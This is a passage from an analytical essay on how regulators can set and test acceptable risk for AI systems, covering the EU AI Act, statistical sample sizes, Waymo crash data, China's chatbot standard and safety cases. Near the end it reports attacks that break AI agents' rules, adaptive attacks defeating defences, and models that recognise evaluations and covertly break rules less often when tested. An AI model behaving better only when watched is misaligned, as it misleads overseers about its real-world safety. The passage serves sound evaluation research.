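Article 9 of the AI Act doesn't clearly adopt any of the four methods. It requires that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk both be "judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*, consolidated text of July 2026). The overall check matters because small risks add up. If 50 separate hazards, such as poor lighting or a scratched lens, each delay one melanoma patient every two years, together they delay 25 patients a year.

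Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", so a warning in the manual can't replace a feasible fix. They must then add controls, where appropriate, for risks they can't eliminate. They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

Paragraph 3 restricts all of this to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce. Read literally, it would oddly exclude from the article a serious danger that no design could reduce, and nobody would have to judge whether that danger was acceptable. A court might resist that reading, since the overall risk could hardly be acceptable if the assessment left out its largest part.

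Under paragraph 8, the thresholds for testing must suit the intended purpose. The triage tool's provider might promise that the tool will miss at most 10% of melanomas. The provider has to set this threshold before testing, so it can't choose a pass mark to fit the results, but it can still choose an easy one. The article also doesn't specify how confident the provider must be that the tool meets the threshold. A provider could therefore claim success if the tool missed 10% of melanomas in a small trial, even if the true rate might well be 15%.

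A harmonised standard may fill some of these gaps. According to StandICT.eu's *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, defining the acceptable residual risk is a key task under the planned European standard on AI risk management. But that standard covers a broad range of products and services, and a single figure for acceptable risk seems unlikely to suit both lifts and CV tools.

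### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

The Commission's 2021 draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that this was unworkable because a provider can always add one more safeguard, and the draft did not specify when to stop.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino drew their main evidence from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to a risk management standard that let manufacturers consider costs. The revised version required manufacturers to reduce risks "without there being room for economic considerations". An industry group for the bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when manufacturers could stop reducing risks, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. They concluded that such a rule leads companies to hide the trade-offs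 they make, which is a poor way to earn trust.

They preferred a reasonableness test, borrowed from negligence law, based on how likely and how severe the harm would be, what a precaution would cost and how much it would reduce the system's usefulness. Under this test, a regulator could still refuse a system whose risks the provider has reduced as far as possible, if it remains too dangerous for the little good it does.

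The obvious objection is that engineers would be weighing other people's rights against their employer's costs. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that this is a strong objection. Their answer is that regulators should give detailed guidance and that affected people should have a say. That answer depends on institutions outside the company, and lawmakers adopted only part of what the two authors supported:

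| Proposal for Article 9 | Final text |
|---|---|
| Commission: reduce risks "as far as possible" | Replaced by "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Council: cover only risks the provider can reasonably reduce | Adopted |
| Parliament: risks "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Reasonably" left out |
| Parliament: weigh measures against the system's benefits | Left out |
| Parliament: involve experts and outside stakeholders when relevant | Left out |

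Taken alone, "technically feasible" is hardly more lenient than "as far as possible", because a €3 million safeguard can be feasible. Teichmann nevertheless reads the final article as requiring risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. On that reading, the triage tool's provider must add the €300,000 model but not the €3 million version. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require neither, since both cost more than the €240,000 of harm they prevent. Teichmann's reading fits paragraph 3 better than the literal one does, because it is hard to call a risk reasonably reducible if reducing it costs more than twelve times the harm avoided.

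The act is less clear on whether a provider may argue that a system's benefits make a higher risk acceptable. The word "acceptable" is broad enough to include benefits, and supporting innovation is one of the act's aims. But Ebers, who criticised the act's fixed risk classes, thinks it leaves no room for this argument, and the final text supports him by omitting Parliament's proposal to weigh benefits expressly. If he is right, a triage tool that saves lives gets no more leeway than a program that decides who receives a bonus.

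### How sure to be

Once the regulator has set a limit, it can work out how sure it needs to be from the losses that the two possible mistakes would cause. Let *p* be the probability that the system is safe, meaning that it stays within the limit. Let *C* be the loss from approving an unsafe system, and *R* the loss from refusing a safe one.

Approving the system does harm only if it is unsafe, so the expected cost of approval is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Refusing it does harm only if it is safe, so the expected cost of refusal is *p* × *R*. Approval is better when (1 − *p*) × *C* is less than *p* × *R*. Rearranging gives the rule:

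**Approve when p > C / (C + R)**

If a false approval does nine times as much harm as a false refusal, the regulator needs to be more than 90% sure that an application is safe enough before approving it. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, anything above 50% is enough, and if the ratio is 99 to 1, the regulator must be more than 99% sure. Regulators seldom know the ratio exactly. If it could be anywhere from 4 to 19, the required probability ranges from 80% to 95%.

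The harm from a false approval depends partly on how quickly somebody notices the mistake. Suppose the ratio of 9 is based on an unsafe triage tool staying in use for a year. If monitoring could expose the problem within a month, *C* would fall to about a twelfth of its value, or 0.75 × *R*, and the threshold would drop to 43%. The regulator could then approve a tool that was more likely to be unsafe than safe. That would be reckless for this tool, because a missed melanoma may take longer than a month to be discovered.

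The formula treats every unsafe tool alike. With a limit of 30 missed melanomas, a tool that misses 31 counts the same as one that misses 150. A more careful calculation would estimate the harm at each possible miss rate and weight it by the probability of that rate. The formula also leaves out the option of running another trial before deciding, which can be better than either approving or refusing now.

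*p* is easy to confuse with the confidence level of a statistical test. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe tools and correctly passes 90% of safe ones. If 20 of every 100 tools submitted are unsafe, the test passes 1 unsafe tool and 72 safe ones, so a tool that passes has a 99% chance of being safe. If 80 of every 100 are unsafe, it passes 4 unsafe tools and 18 safe ones, and the chance is 82%. A regulator that needed 90% could rely on the test in the first case but not in the second.

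Drug regulators mostly use one statistical threshold for every disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) estimated, for different illnesses, the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from rejecting an effective one. They found the usual threshold much too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, and somewhat too lenient for less deadly conditions. By the same reasoning, a regulator would need more certainty about an AI tool that replaces a good service than about one for people who would otherwise wait three months.

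### Letting an authority set the number

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority fix the acceptable failure rate before anybody tests the system. The authority also defines the conditions in which the rate must hold. Engineers then estimate an upper bound on the true failure rate by sampling, and the system passes only if that bound is no higher than the acceptable rate.

Levy and Perl illustrate this with an automatic emergency brake that has to recognise pedestrians, using aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours. The authority and the developer divide the limit among sources of failure such as glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, and weight each by how often it occurs. Suppose glare causes 4 failures per billion hours while present, and is present 10% of the time. It then contributes 0.4 failures per billion hours to the total. Scratches, with a rate of 20, are present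 1% of the time and contribute 0.2. Sensor noise, which is always present, contributes 0.3. The total is 0.9, just within the limit. The example is a proof of concept, and they did not certify a real brake.

The proposal would fix a clear weakness of Article 9, since providers could no longer set their own pass marks. People who disagreed with the number would know what it was and could argue for another. Anyone with access to the system could repeat the test to check the result.

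But the part that Levy and Perl leave to engineers still involves value judgements. They have the authority set the failure rate and the test conditions, but not the level of confidence, which is 99% in one of their examples. The right level depends on how bad it would be to approve an unsafe application or to refuse a safe one, and engineers are no better placed to judge that than to choose the failure rate. The authority should therefore set the confidence level too.

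The test conditions are another difficulty, because Levy and Perl let engineers narrow them if the statistical method doesn't work for the agreed conditions, and mark the rest as uncertified. A brake might get a certificate for dry roads only. That isn't misleading if the car never relies on the brake in the rain, but otherwise the certificate omits the conditions in which drivers may need it most. Levy and Perl also don't say how the authority should choose the failure rate, except that it must use a legitimate public process.

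### Harms to rights

Levy and Perl exclude fairness from their certificate. Including it would be difficult, because discrimination often appears only in a pattern of decisions. If the CV-ranking tool rejects a qualified woman, the rejection may be an ordinary mistake. An authority would have to compare how the tool treats women and men overall, and choose a measure of equal treatment.

Reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 in the first group are qualified but only 20 in the second. The tool shortlists 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups, so its error rates are equal. In the first group it shortlists 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people, so 80% of those shortlisted are qualified. In the second it shortlists 16 of each, so only 50% are qualified. An employer who noticed this might start to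 distrust shortlisted applicants from the second group. Unless the tool is perfect, it can't equalise both the error rates and the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified while the groups differ in this way. An authority could still choose a measure and set a limit, but it would be deciding what fairness means as well as how much unfairness to allow.

A limit might also look like permission. Nobody would accept a law that let employers discriminate against one applicant in every thousand. American employment guidelines of 1978 avoided this problem by using a number as a warning sign. If one group's selection rate was below four-fifths of the highest group's, agencies generally treated that as evidence of adverse impact, but a higher rate did not make discrimination lawful. A premarket limit for AI could work the same way. A tool that exceeded the limit could not be sold, and an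 applicant rejected by a tool within it could still bring a claim.

Even a strict limit on errors would be the wrong test for some uses, such as reading employees' emotions, because the objection to them doesn't depend on how often the system is wrong.

### Risks that fall on one group

A low overall risk can conceal a high one for a minority. Suppose 190 of the 200 melanoma patients have light skin and 10 have dark skin:

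| Patients with melanoma | Missed by doctors' letters | Missed by the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 190 with light skin | 27 | 14 |
| 10 with dark skin | 3 | 6 |
| All 200 | 30 | 20 |

The tool reduces the total number of missed melanomas by a third but doubles the number among patients with dark skin. A regulator that compared only the total with present practice would approve it. A regulator using the approval formula might also approve it, because the formula adds up losses without recording who bears them. Approval would harm patients with dark skin, but refusal would deny patients with light skin the tool's benefit.

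Levy and Perl's weighting for the emergency brake would make this worse. Giving little weight to a scratched lens makes sense if scratches are rare, but an authority that weighted groups of patients in the same way would give little weight to the safety of any small group. A separate limit for each group would prevent this, although small groups provide less evidence.

Britain's draft principles for driverless vehicles come closer to a solution. Principle 6 calls for avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", so a vehicle that saved many drivers by endangering cyclists should not pass, but the Department for Transport does not define "disproportionate". Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, but it sets no separate limit for them.

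The regulator could approve the triage tool on condition that a dermatologist reviews every photograph of dark skin. The other patients would get the faster service, and nobody would face a higher risk than before. But patients with dark skin would gain little until the provider improved the tool, and the provider might have little commercial reason to do so for 10 of the 200 melanoma patients. An expiry date on the approval would give the provider a commercial reason to improve the tool.

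## How much testing is enough

Once a regulator has decided how much risk to allow and how sure it must be, it can calculate how many tests an application has to pass. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt. If the triage tool labelled 100 melanoma photographs correctly, it might still miss one melanoma in every 50, because a tool with that error rate would label all 100 correctly about 13% of the time.

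### A test without failures

Suppose an application fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that the trials are independent, so one result gives no information about the next. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3, so the highest plausible failure rate is about **3/n**. After 1,000 clean trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. Showing a rate below aviation's one failure in a billion flight hours would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

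The 95% is the test's minimum chance of catching an application that fails once in 10,000 uses or more often, because such an application has at most a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. A regulator that wants 99% confidence needs about 46,000 failure-free trials.

Each failure during the test raises the number of trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000:

| Failures during the test | Trials needed |
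|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

The tester has to choose a row of the table before starting. Suppose a provider plans 30,000 trials, sees one failure and extends the test to 47,000. This gives the application a second chance to pass, so one with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 now has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Testing new versions until one passes raises the chance further. If ten versions all have that failure rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through the 30,000 trials without a failure.

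Requiring a test with no failures also rejects many applications that are safe enough. An application that fails once in 20,000 uses has half the failure rate the limit allows, but only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the limit. The longer test that allows five failures would pass the same application 57% of the time, so a provider with a good product may prefer to pay for more trials.

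These figures depend on the trials being independent. Testing a tool on 100 photographs of each of 300 patients gives much less evidence than testing it on one photograph of each of 30,000 patients, because a tool that misreads one photograph of a lesion will probably misread the others of that lesion.

### Miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. They asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the answer as 275 million miles without a death, based on a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, and a single death would raise the required distance to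 about 435 million miles. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

Less serious crashes are more common, so it takes fewer miles to learn about them. The two crash rates in the table are for human drivers in the cities where Waymo's robotaxis operate. The death rate is the national rate for 2013, which Kalra and Paddock used.

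| Event | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

No large fleet avoids all injuries, so in practice researchers compare crash rates. Waymo published a comparison for the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. The cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

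The distance is almost exactly what Kalra and Paddock asked for, but it doesn't show how Waymo compares on deaths. Their figure assumes that nobody dies, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately. The company considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison.

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same areas, including drunk or tired drivers. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of a city where its own cars drive most, using a method its researchers described in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because about 32% of injury crashes never reach police records. Without that correction the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so most of the difference would remain.

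Other limits are harder to remove. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. None of its cities gets much snow. The comparison leaves out freeways, so it provides little evidence about safety there. It also cannot show directly whether the cars meet Britain's "careful and competent" standard, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Newer cars are a somewhat stricter benchmark because they have better safety equipment, but the 92% reduction in bodily injury claims that the Department for Transport cites falls only to 90% when the comparison is limited to cars from 2018 to 2021.

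An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports the general result. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. The researchers judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes they reviewed from all companies belonged in the police-report category. They could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors, which report their crashes but not their mileage.

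None of this evidence was available when Waymo opened its robotaxi service in 2020. The public helped produce it by riding in the cars and sharing the road with them. The 271.3 million miles also combine many software releases, and each new release starts with no miles of its own. To decide whether a release is safe enough beforehand, Waymo has to use other evidence, such as simulation. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced a human driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A simulation like this can test a new release in advance, but its results depend on whether the simulated road users behave like real ones.

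### Finding enough sick patients

The triage tool will miss some melanomas, so its provider has to estimate how many. A test's sensitivity is the share of sick patients that it identifies. Suppose the provider expects a sensitivity of 95% and wants to show that the true figure is unlikely to be below 90%. The usual approximation for the margin of error, at 95% confidence, is:

**Margin = 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)**

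Here *s* is the sensitivity and *n* is the number of trial patients with melanoma. If *s* is 0.95 and the margin is 0.05, *n* is about 73. Healthy patients don't count towards *n* because they have no melanoma to miss. If 2% of the people who send in photographs have melanoma, the provider needs about 3,650 participants to find 73 who do.

The approximation is too optimistic for such a small group. If the tool found 69 of the 73 melanomas, the exact lower bound would be about 87%. To reach an exact lower bound of about 90%, the provider would need roughly 140 melanoma patients among 7,000 participants, and the tool could miss no more than seven melanomas.

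Testing a tool on a subgroup requires a far larger trial. In the earlier example, 10 of every 200 melanoma patients had dark skin. The trial with 3,650 participants would include about four such patients. Even if the tool found all four melanomas, it might miss half of the melanomas on dark skin in the long run. To find 73 melanoma patients with dark skin, the provider would need to recruit about 73,000 people from the same population.

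The provider could instead collect photographs of confirmed melanomas from hospital archives. This is much cheaper but may make the test easier, since archives are likely to contain more of the cases that doctors recognised. The provider also has to find out which of the patients the tool labelled "not urgent" had melanoma. If only patients labelled "urgent" get a biopsy, nobody will discover the missed melanomas, and the tool will seem to have found them all.

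### A pass mark for chatbots

A biopsy can show whether the triage tool was right, but a chatbot's reply can be wrong in many ways. China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 lists 31 of them and sets pass marks for generative AI services. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The 31 risks appear in the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025):

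- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation;
- inaccurate or unhelpful content in services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

Appendix B of the standard describes how to test a chatbot. The assessor draws questions at random from three banks:

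| Type of question | Minimum in the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human review and 1,000 for automated review | At least 90% of replies free of all 31 risks, in both reviews |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

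Without the limit on wrong refusals, a provider could pass with a chatbot that refused to answer anything. The questions a chatbot should answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so it cannot avoid every sensitive topic.

If 900 of 1,000 replies are acceptable, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 88% to 92%. A chatbot with a true rate of 89% would pass a single review about one time in six. The standard does not account for this sampling error. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 90%, an assessor would need to see about 915 acceptable replies out of 1,000. The refusal tests use 300 questions, so the margin of error at the pass mark is about 2.5 points.

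The question bank concentrates on risky subjects, so a 90% pass rate does not mean that one in ten ordinary replies is harmful. Suppose one in every 1,000 questions from real users resembles those in the bank, and the chatbot answers 10% of these badly. Then 1 in 10,000 of all its replies would be bad, and a service that answers 10 million questions a day would still give 1,000 bad replies a day.

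The pass mark also applies to an average score, which can hide complete failure on one risk. A bank of 2,000 questions may contain as few as 50 about promoting terrorism, and a sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. The chatbot could give bad replies to all 25 and still score 97.5% if its other replies were acceptable. The score also gives no extra weight to severe failures, so a sexist remark counts as much as incitement to terrorism. A separate pass mark for each risk would help, but 25 questions are too few to measure any risk well. Even if all 25 replies were acceptable, the true failure rate could still be 11%.

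The standard suggests that providers also use a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training. If a provider then tested the model's safety with the same questions, a high score might mean only that the model had learned the answers to those questions.

### Estimating rare failures from small samples

Levy and Perl want to certify AI systems with two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need far fewer trials than the 3/n rule. The tools measure how close a system comes to failing, as well as whether it fails. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, explain how this works for an image classifier:

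1. Take a picture that the classifier labels correctly, and make 1,000 copies with small random changes to the pixels.
2. Run the classifier on each copy, and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these 1,000 scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a Box-Cox transformation, which raises every score to a suitable power, and check again. If the scores still don't fit, stop without a result.
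4. Use the average and spread of the scores to calculate how much of the curve lies above a chosen threshold, such as 60% confidence in a wrong label.

In one example, the average score was 0.499 and the standard deviation was 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so about 4% of random changes would cause a confident mistake.

The method can estimate a failure rate even if none of the 1,000 copies fails, because it extrapolates from a bell curve fitted to their scores. The estimate is therefore only as good as the curve's fit at its far end, where there are few or no scores to check it against. Suppose one change in 100,000 triggers an unusual error. A sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing it, and the scores in that sample may fit a bell curve very well. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a narrow but catastrophic weakness could escape the test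 this way.

The scores often don't follow a bell curve before they are transformed. When Levy and Katz tried the method on 10,000 small pictures of things such as cats and trucks, fewer than 13% produced scores that did. With the transformation, the method gave a result for 82% of the cases in one experiment and 90% in another. A regulator would need to know why the method failed on the rest, since they may include the pictures that the classifier handles worst.

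RoMA examines one picture at a time. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends it by averaging the results for 100 pictures from each category. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, but the tolerance for error was 5 percentage points, so a score of 99.52% could mean a failure rate of about 5.5%. gRoMA also leaves out pictures that the classifier gets wrong in their original form. The classifier had an accuracy of 93.7%, so these mistakes were more common than the failures that gRoMA measured.

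gRoMA estimates its error with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula for how far a sample's average is likely to be from the true average. The formula needs firm limits on the individual values. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz set these limits at five standard deviations from the average, which made an error above 5 points look very unlikely. But a picture's score can be anything from 0% to 100%. With 0% and 100% as the limits, the formula only guarantees that the chance of overestimating the average by 5 points or more is at most 61%, which is of little use to a regulator. Certifying Levy and Perl's rate of one failure in a billion on the same basis, with 99% confidence, would take more than two billion billion pictures.

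Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, checked RoMA against Exact Count, an algorithm that divides up all possible inputs and calculates the exact share that fail. On six small networks, which failed on 10.6% to 95% of inputs, the two methods agreed to within one percentage point. This is good evidence that RoMA is accurate for high failure rates but weak evidence for low ones, because an error of one point is a hundred times as large as a limit of 1 in 10,000. Levy, Ashrov and Katz also tried both methods on five networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. RoMA produced estimates within 16 minutes, but Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours, so nobody knows how accurate those estimates were.

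The same study tested two versions of BERT, a small language model, on classifying sentences as positive or negative. When the researchers introduced typing errors, the scores did not fit a bell curve even after the transformation. RoMA's estimates were still close to the true values, at 94.44% against 94.61% for one version and 93.94% against 93.84% for the other. But a chatbot writes its own replies instead of choosing between two labels, so somebody has to decide which replies count as failures before any tool can estimate how common they are.

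### When the test differs from real use

All these calculations assume that the trials are a fair sample of how people will use the application. Suppose the triage tool passes all 30,000 trials, but 10% of the photographs it receives in use come from a type of camera that the provider never tested. If the tool fails on 1% of those, its overall failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the highest rate the trials seemed to allow.

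Such differences can be large. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a warning tool from the medical software company Epic on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis and was much worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones than the developer had reported. A hospital can reduce this problem by running a tool on its own patients for a few months without showing staff the results. This shows how the tool handles local cameras and patients, but not whether staff would rely on it too much.

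Slightly rewording a prompt can change whether a chatbot refuses a harmful request. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), cited by Levy and Perl, Stanovsky and colleagues report that leading language models switched between refusing and complying in 5% to 20% of cases after such changes. Suppose a chatbot passes China's test by refusing 96% of the questions it should refuse. If a rewording turned 5% of those refusals into answers, its score would fall to about 91%, and it would fail.

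Testers can ask each question in several ways, but the extra answers aren't fully independent trials. If they ask 100 questions in ten wordings each, and the results for different wordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 182 independent ones.

Random sampling is also a poor guide to how a system will handle deliberate attacks, because attackers look for inputs that make it fail. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which people submitted 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents. Just over 60,000 of the attacks succeeded, or about 3%, but nearly all the agents broke their rules within 10 to 100 attempts for most of the forbidden behaviours.

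Defences can also look strong only because testers used old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences against attacks on language models. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A regulator should therefore ask how much effort the testers made and whether they could change their methods after a failed attempt. RoMA would not help here, because it assumes that changes to the input are random.

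A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) examined this by giving models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and others from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test 83% of the time, and human judges 92%. Models have become much more capable since then, so current ones would probably do better.

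Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is evidence that it can. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models secretly broke rules or withheld information. The models did so less often when their written reasoning mentioned being tested, and more often when the researchers made them less aware of the test.

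A language model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Volkswagen deliberately programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. American regulators discovered this in 2015, after researchers had measured the cars' emissions on the road.

More trials would not correct the error that arises when a model behaves better because it recognises a test. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1% of real conversations, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would measure a failure rate of 0.2%. Running a hundred times as many tests would make that estimate more precise, but the rate for real users would still be 1%.

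## Combining the evidence in a safety case

Test results describe what an application did during the tests. To conclude that it is safe in use, someone has to argue that the tests resembled the intended use, included the misuse the provider could foresee, and took place under the conditions in which people will rely on the application. The triage tool that failed on photographs from an untested camera had passed 30,000 trials, but nobody had a good argument that those results would apply to other cameras.

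A safety case puts this argument in writing so that other people can check it. Britain has required one for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. England's health service has also long asked makers of health software for one. The AI Act requires providers to document their tests and risk management but doesn't explicitly require a safety case.

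### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and described claims, arguments and evidence as the three basic parts of a safety case. Engineers also use the terms "assumption" and "defeater" for what could go wrong with the reasoning. The examples here concern a chatbot that should never recommend a dose.

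- A **claim** is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the chatbot never recommends a dose".
- **Evidence** is a record that establishes a fact, such as the results of 5,000 test conversations.
- An **argument** explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example because the test conversations resemble real ones.
- An **assumption** is something the argument relies on without proving it, such as that the graders noticed every dose.
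- A **defeater** is a reason the argument might fail even if the evidence is accurate. For example, the testers may have written only in English, while many patients write in Polish.

### A safety case for a medicines chatbot

Suppose a company sells hospitals a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. It looks up the patient's prescriptions and the official leaflet for each medicine, then writes an answer. It should pass some questions to a pharmacist, such as those about a suspected overdose or a child's medicine. The regulator allows at most 10 in 10,000 questions to leave a patient with unsafe advice, meaning advice that could seriously harm someone who followed it.

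The top claim is that the chatbot stays within this limit when the hospital's adult patients use it. Three sub-claims support it, covering intended use, foreseeable misuse and operating conditions. The last column shows how much of the limit each of these areas could use up.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Unsafe per 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| It gives unsafe answers to fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary questions | Pharmacists found no unsafe answers to 30,000 questions from the hospital's telephone records | 1 |
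| It answers fewer than 1 in 100 of the questions it should pass on | It answered 4 of 1,000 such questions from testers | 5 |
| It uses an out-of-date list of prescriptions for fewer than 3 in 10,000 questions | 10,000 comparisons with the pharmacy's records found no differences | 3 |

Each sub-claim gives a rate that the test supports with 95% confidence. The last column adds up to 9, which is within the limit. This total is conservative in one respect, because it counts every answer based on an old list as unsafe, although many would do no harm.

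The case also relies on assumptions. The second row uses only 5 of the 10 because the company assumes that the chatbot should pass on 5% of all questions. If the true share were 10%, the total would be about 14 and the case would fail. The case also assumes that the pharmacists recognised every unsafe answer. If they recognised only 80%, the first figure would rise from 1 to 1.25, and the case would still hold.

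A reviewer might then find a defeater in how the company obtained its test questions. Pharmacists ask telephone callers what else they are taking, so the recorded questions include details that patients may not think to type. The company therefore has pharmacists check the chatbot's replies to 10,000 typed questions before patients see them. The pharmacists stop 12 unsafe replies, more than the whole limit allows. Most of these are to patients who also take an over-the-counter painkiller. The company makes the chatbot ask about such medicines first, then repeats the trial with 30,000 new questions. This time the pharmacists find no unsafe replies, and the new trial replaces the telephone questions as evidence.

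The second defeater is that patients may misread a correct answer. Someone told to take "no more than eight tablets a day" might take eight. The company asks 300 patients to read answers and explain what they would do, and none of them describes anything dangerous. But a test with 300 patients can only show that the rate is below about 1 in 100, and the safety case allows only 1 in 10,000. The company therefore stops the chatbot from answering questions about doses of insulin, warfarin and a few other medicines for which mistakes are especially dangerous. This reduces the possible harm but doesn't prove that the rate is within the limit. The safety case should state the remaining doubt openly, and the regulator has to decide whether to accept it.

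### What each kind of evidence can support

Lee and colleagues divide evidence into seven kinds. The table applies them to the medicines chatbot.

| Kind | Example | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Test questions and the study of 300 patients | How the chatbot behaves in conditions like the test | Rare failures and untested conditions |
| Comparative | Pharmacists and the chatbot answer the same questions | That it is no worse than the pharmacists | Whether the pharmacists are safe enough |
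| Risk-based | A model that estimates injuries per year from error rates | How separate risks add up | Whether the model's assumptions are right |
| Expert | Pharmacists list ways to misread an answer | Which hazards matter when data are scarce | How often they occur |
| Formal | A proof that every flagged message reaches a pharmacist's queue | That the software follows an exact rule | Whether it flags the right messages |
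| Operational | Logs and complaints from hospitals that use it | How it performs with real patients | Harm that nobody reports |
| Mechanistic | An analysis of what inside the model triggers a refusal | Why it refuses | How often it will fail to refuse |

Formal evidence is the strongest of these for a narrow claim. A test of 1,000 flagged messages leaves some doubt about the next one, but a sound proof covers every flagged message, as long as the hospital runs the software the company verified. The proof doesn't cover a patient who describes an overdose in words the software doesn't flag, so the company also needs empirical evidence about the flagging.

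Operational evidence, by contrast, has the advantage of coming from real patients, but a new application has none. A company can collect some in a supervised trial, as in the example. It can also use records from an earlier product if it can show that the two products are similar enough.

It is easy to go wrong when inferring that a new system is safe from the record of a similar one. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a new diagnostic tool has the same model and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface has changed, so the developer infers that the new tool is safe. But an interface can change what doctors do with the output. If the old screen showed "possible tumour, 60%" and the new one shows a red or green light, doctors may stop looking at the scans marked green. The old tool's record would then be weak evidence that the new one is safe.

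In another of their examples, a new language model is inferred to be safe because it does at least as well as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks. Lee and colleagues found throughout the 112 studies that developers often compare a system with a baseline without establishing that the baseline is safe, and this example has the same weakness. They also found that many safety cases don't specify how independent, recent or reproducible the evidence has to be, and that at most 10% of the studies connected claims to monitoring after release. A regulator can therefore be unable to check a safety case even when it has all the right parts.

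### Driverless vehicles

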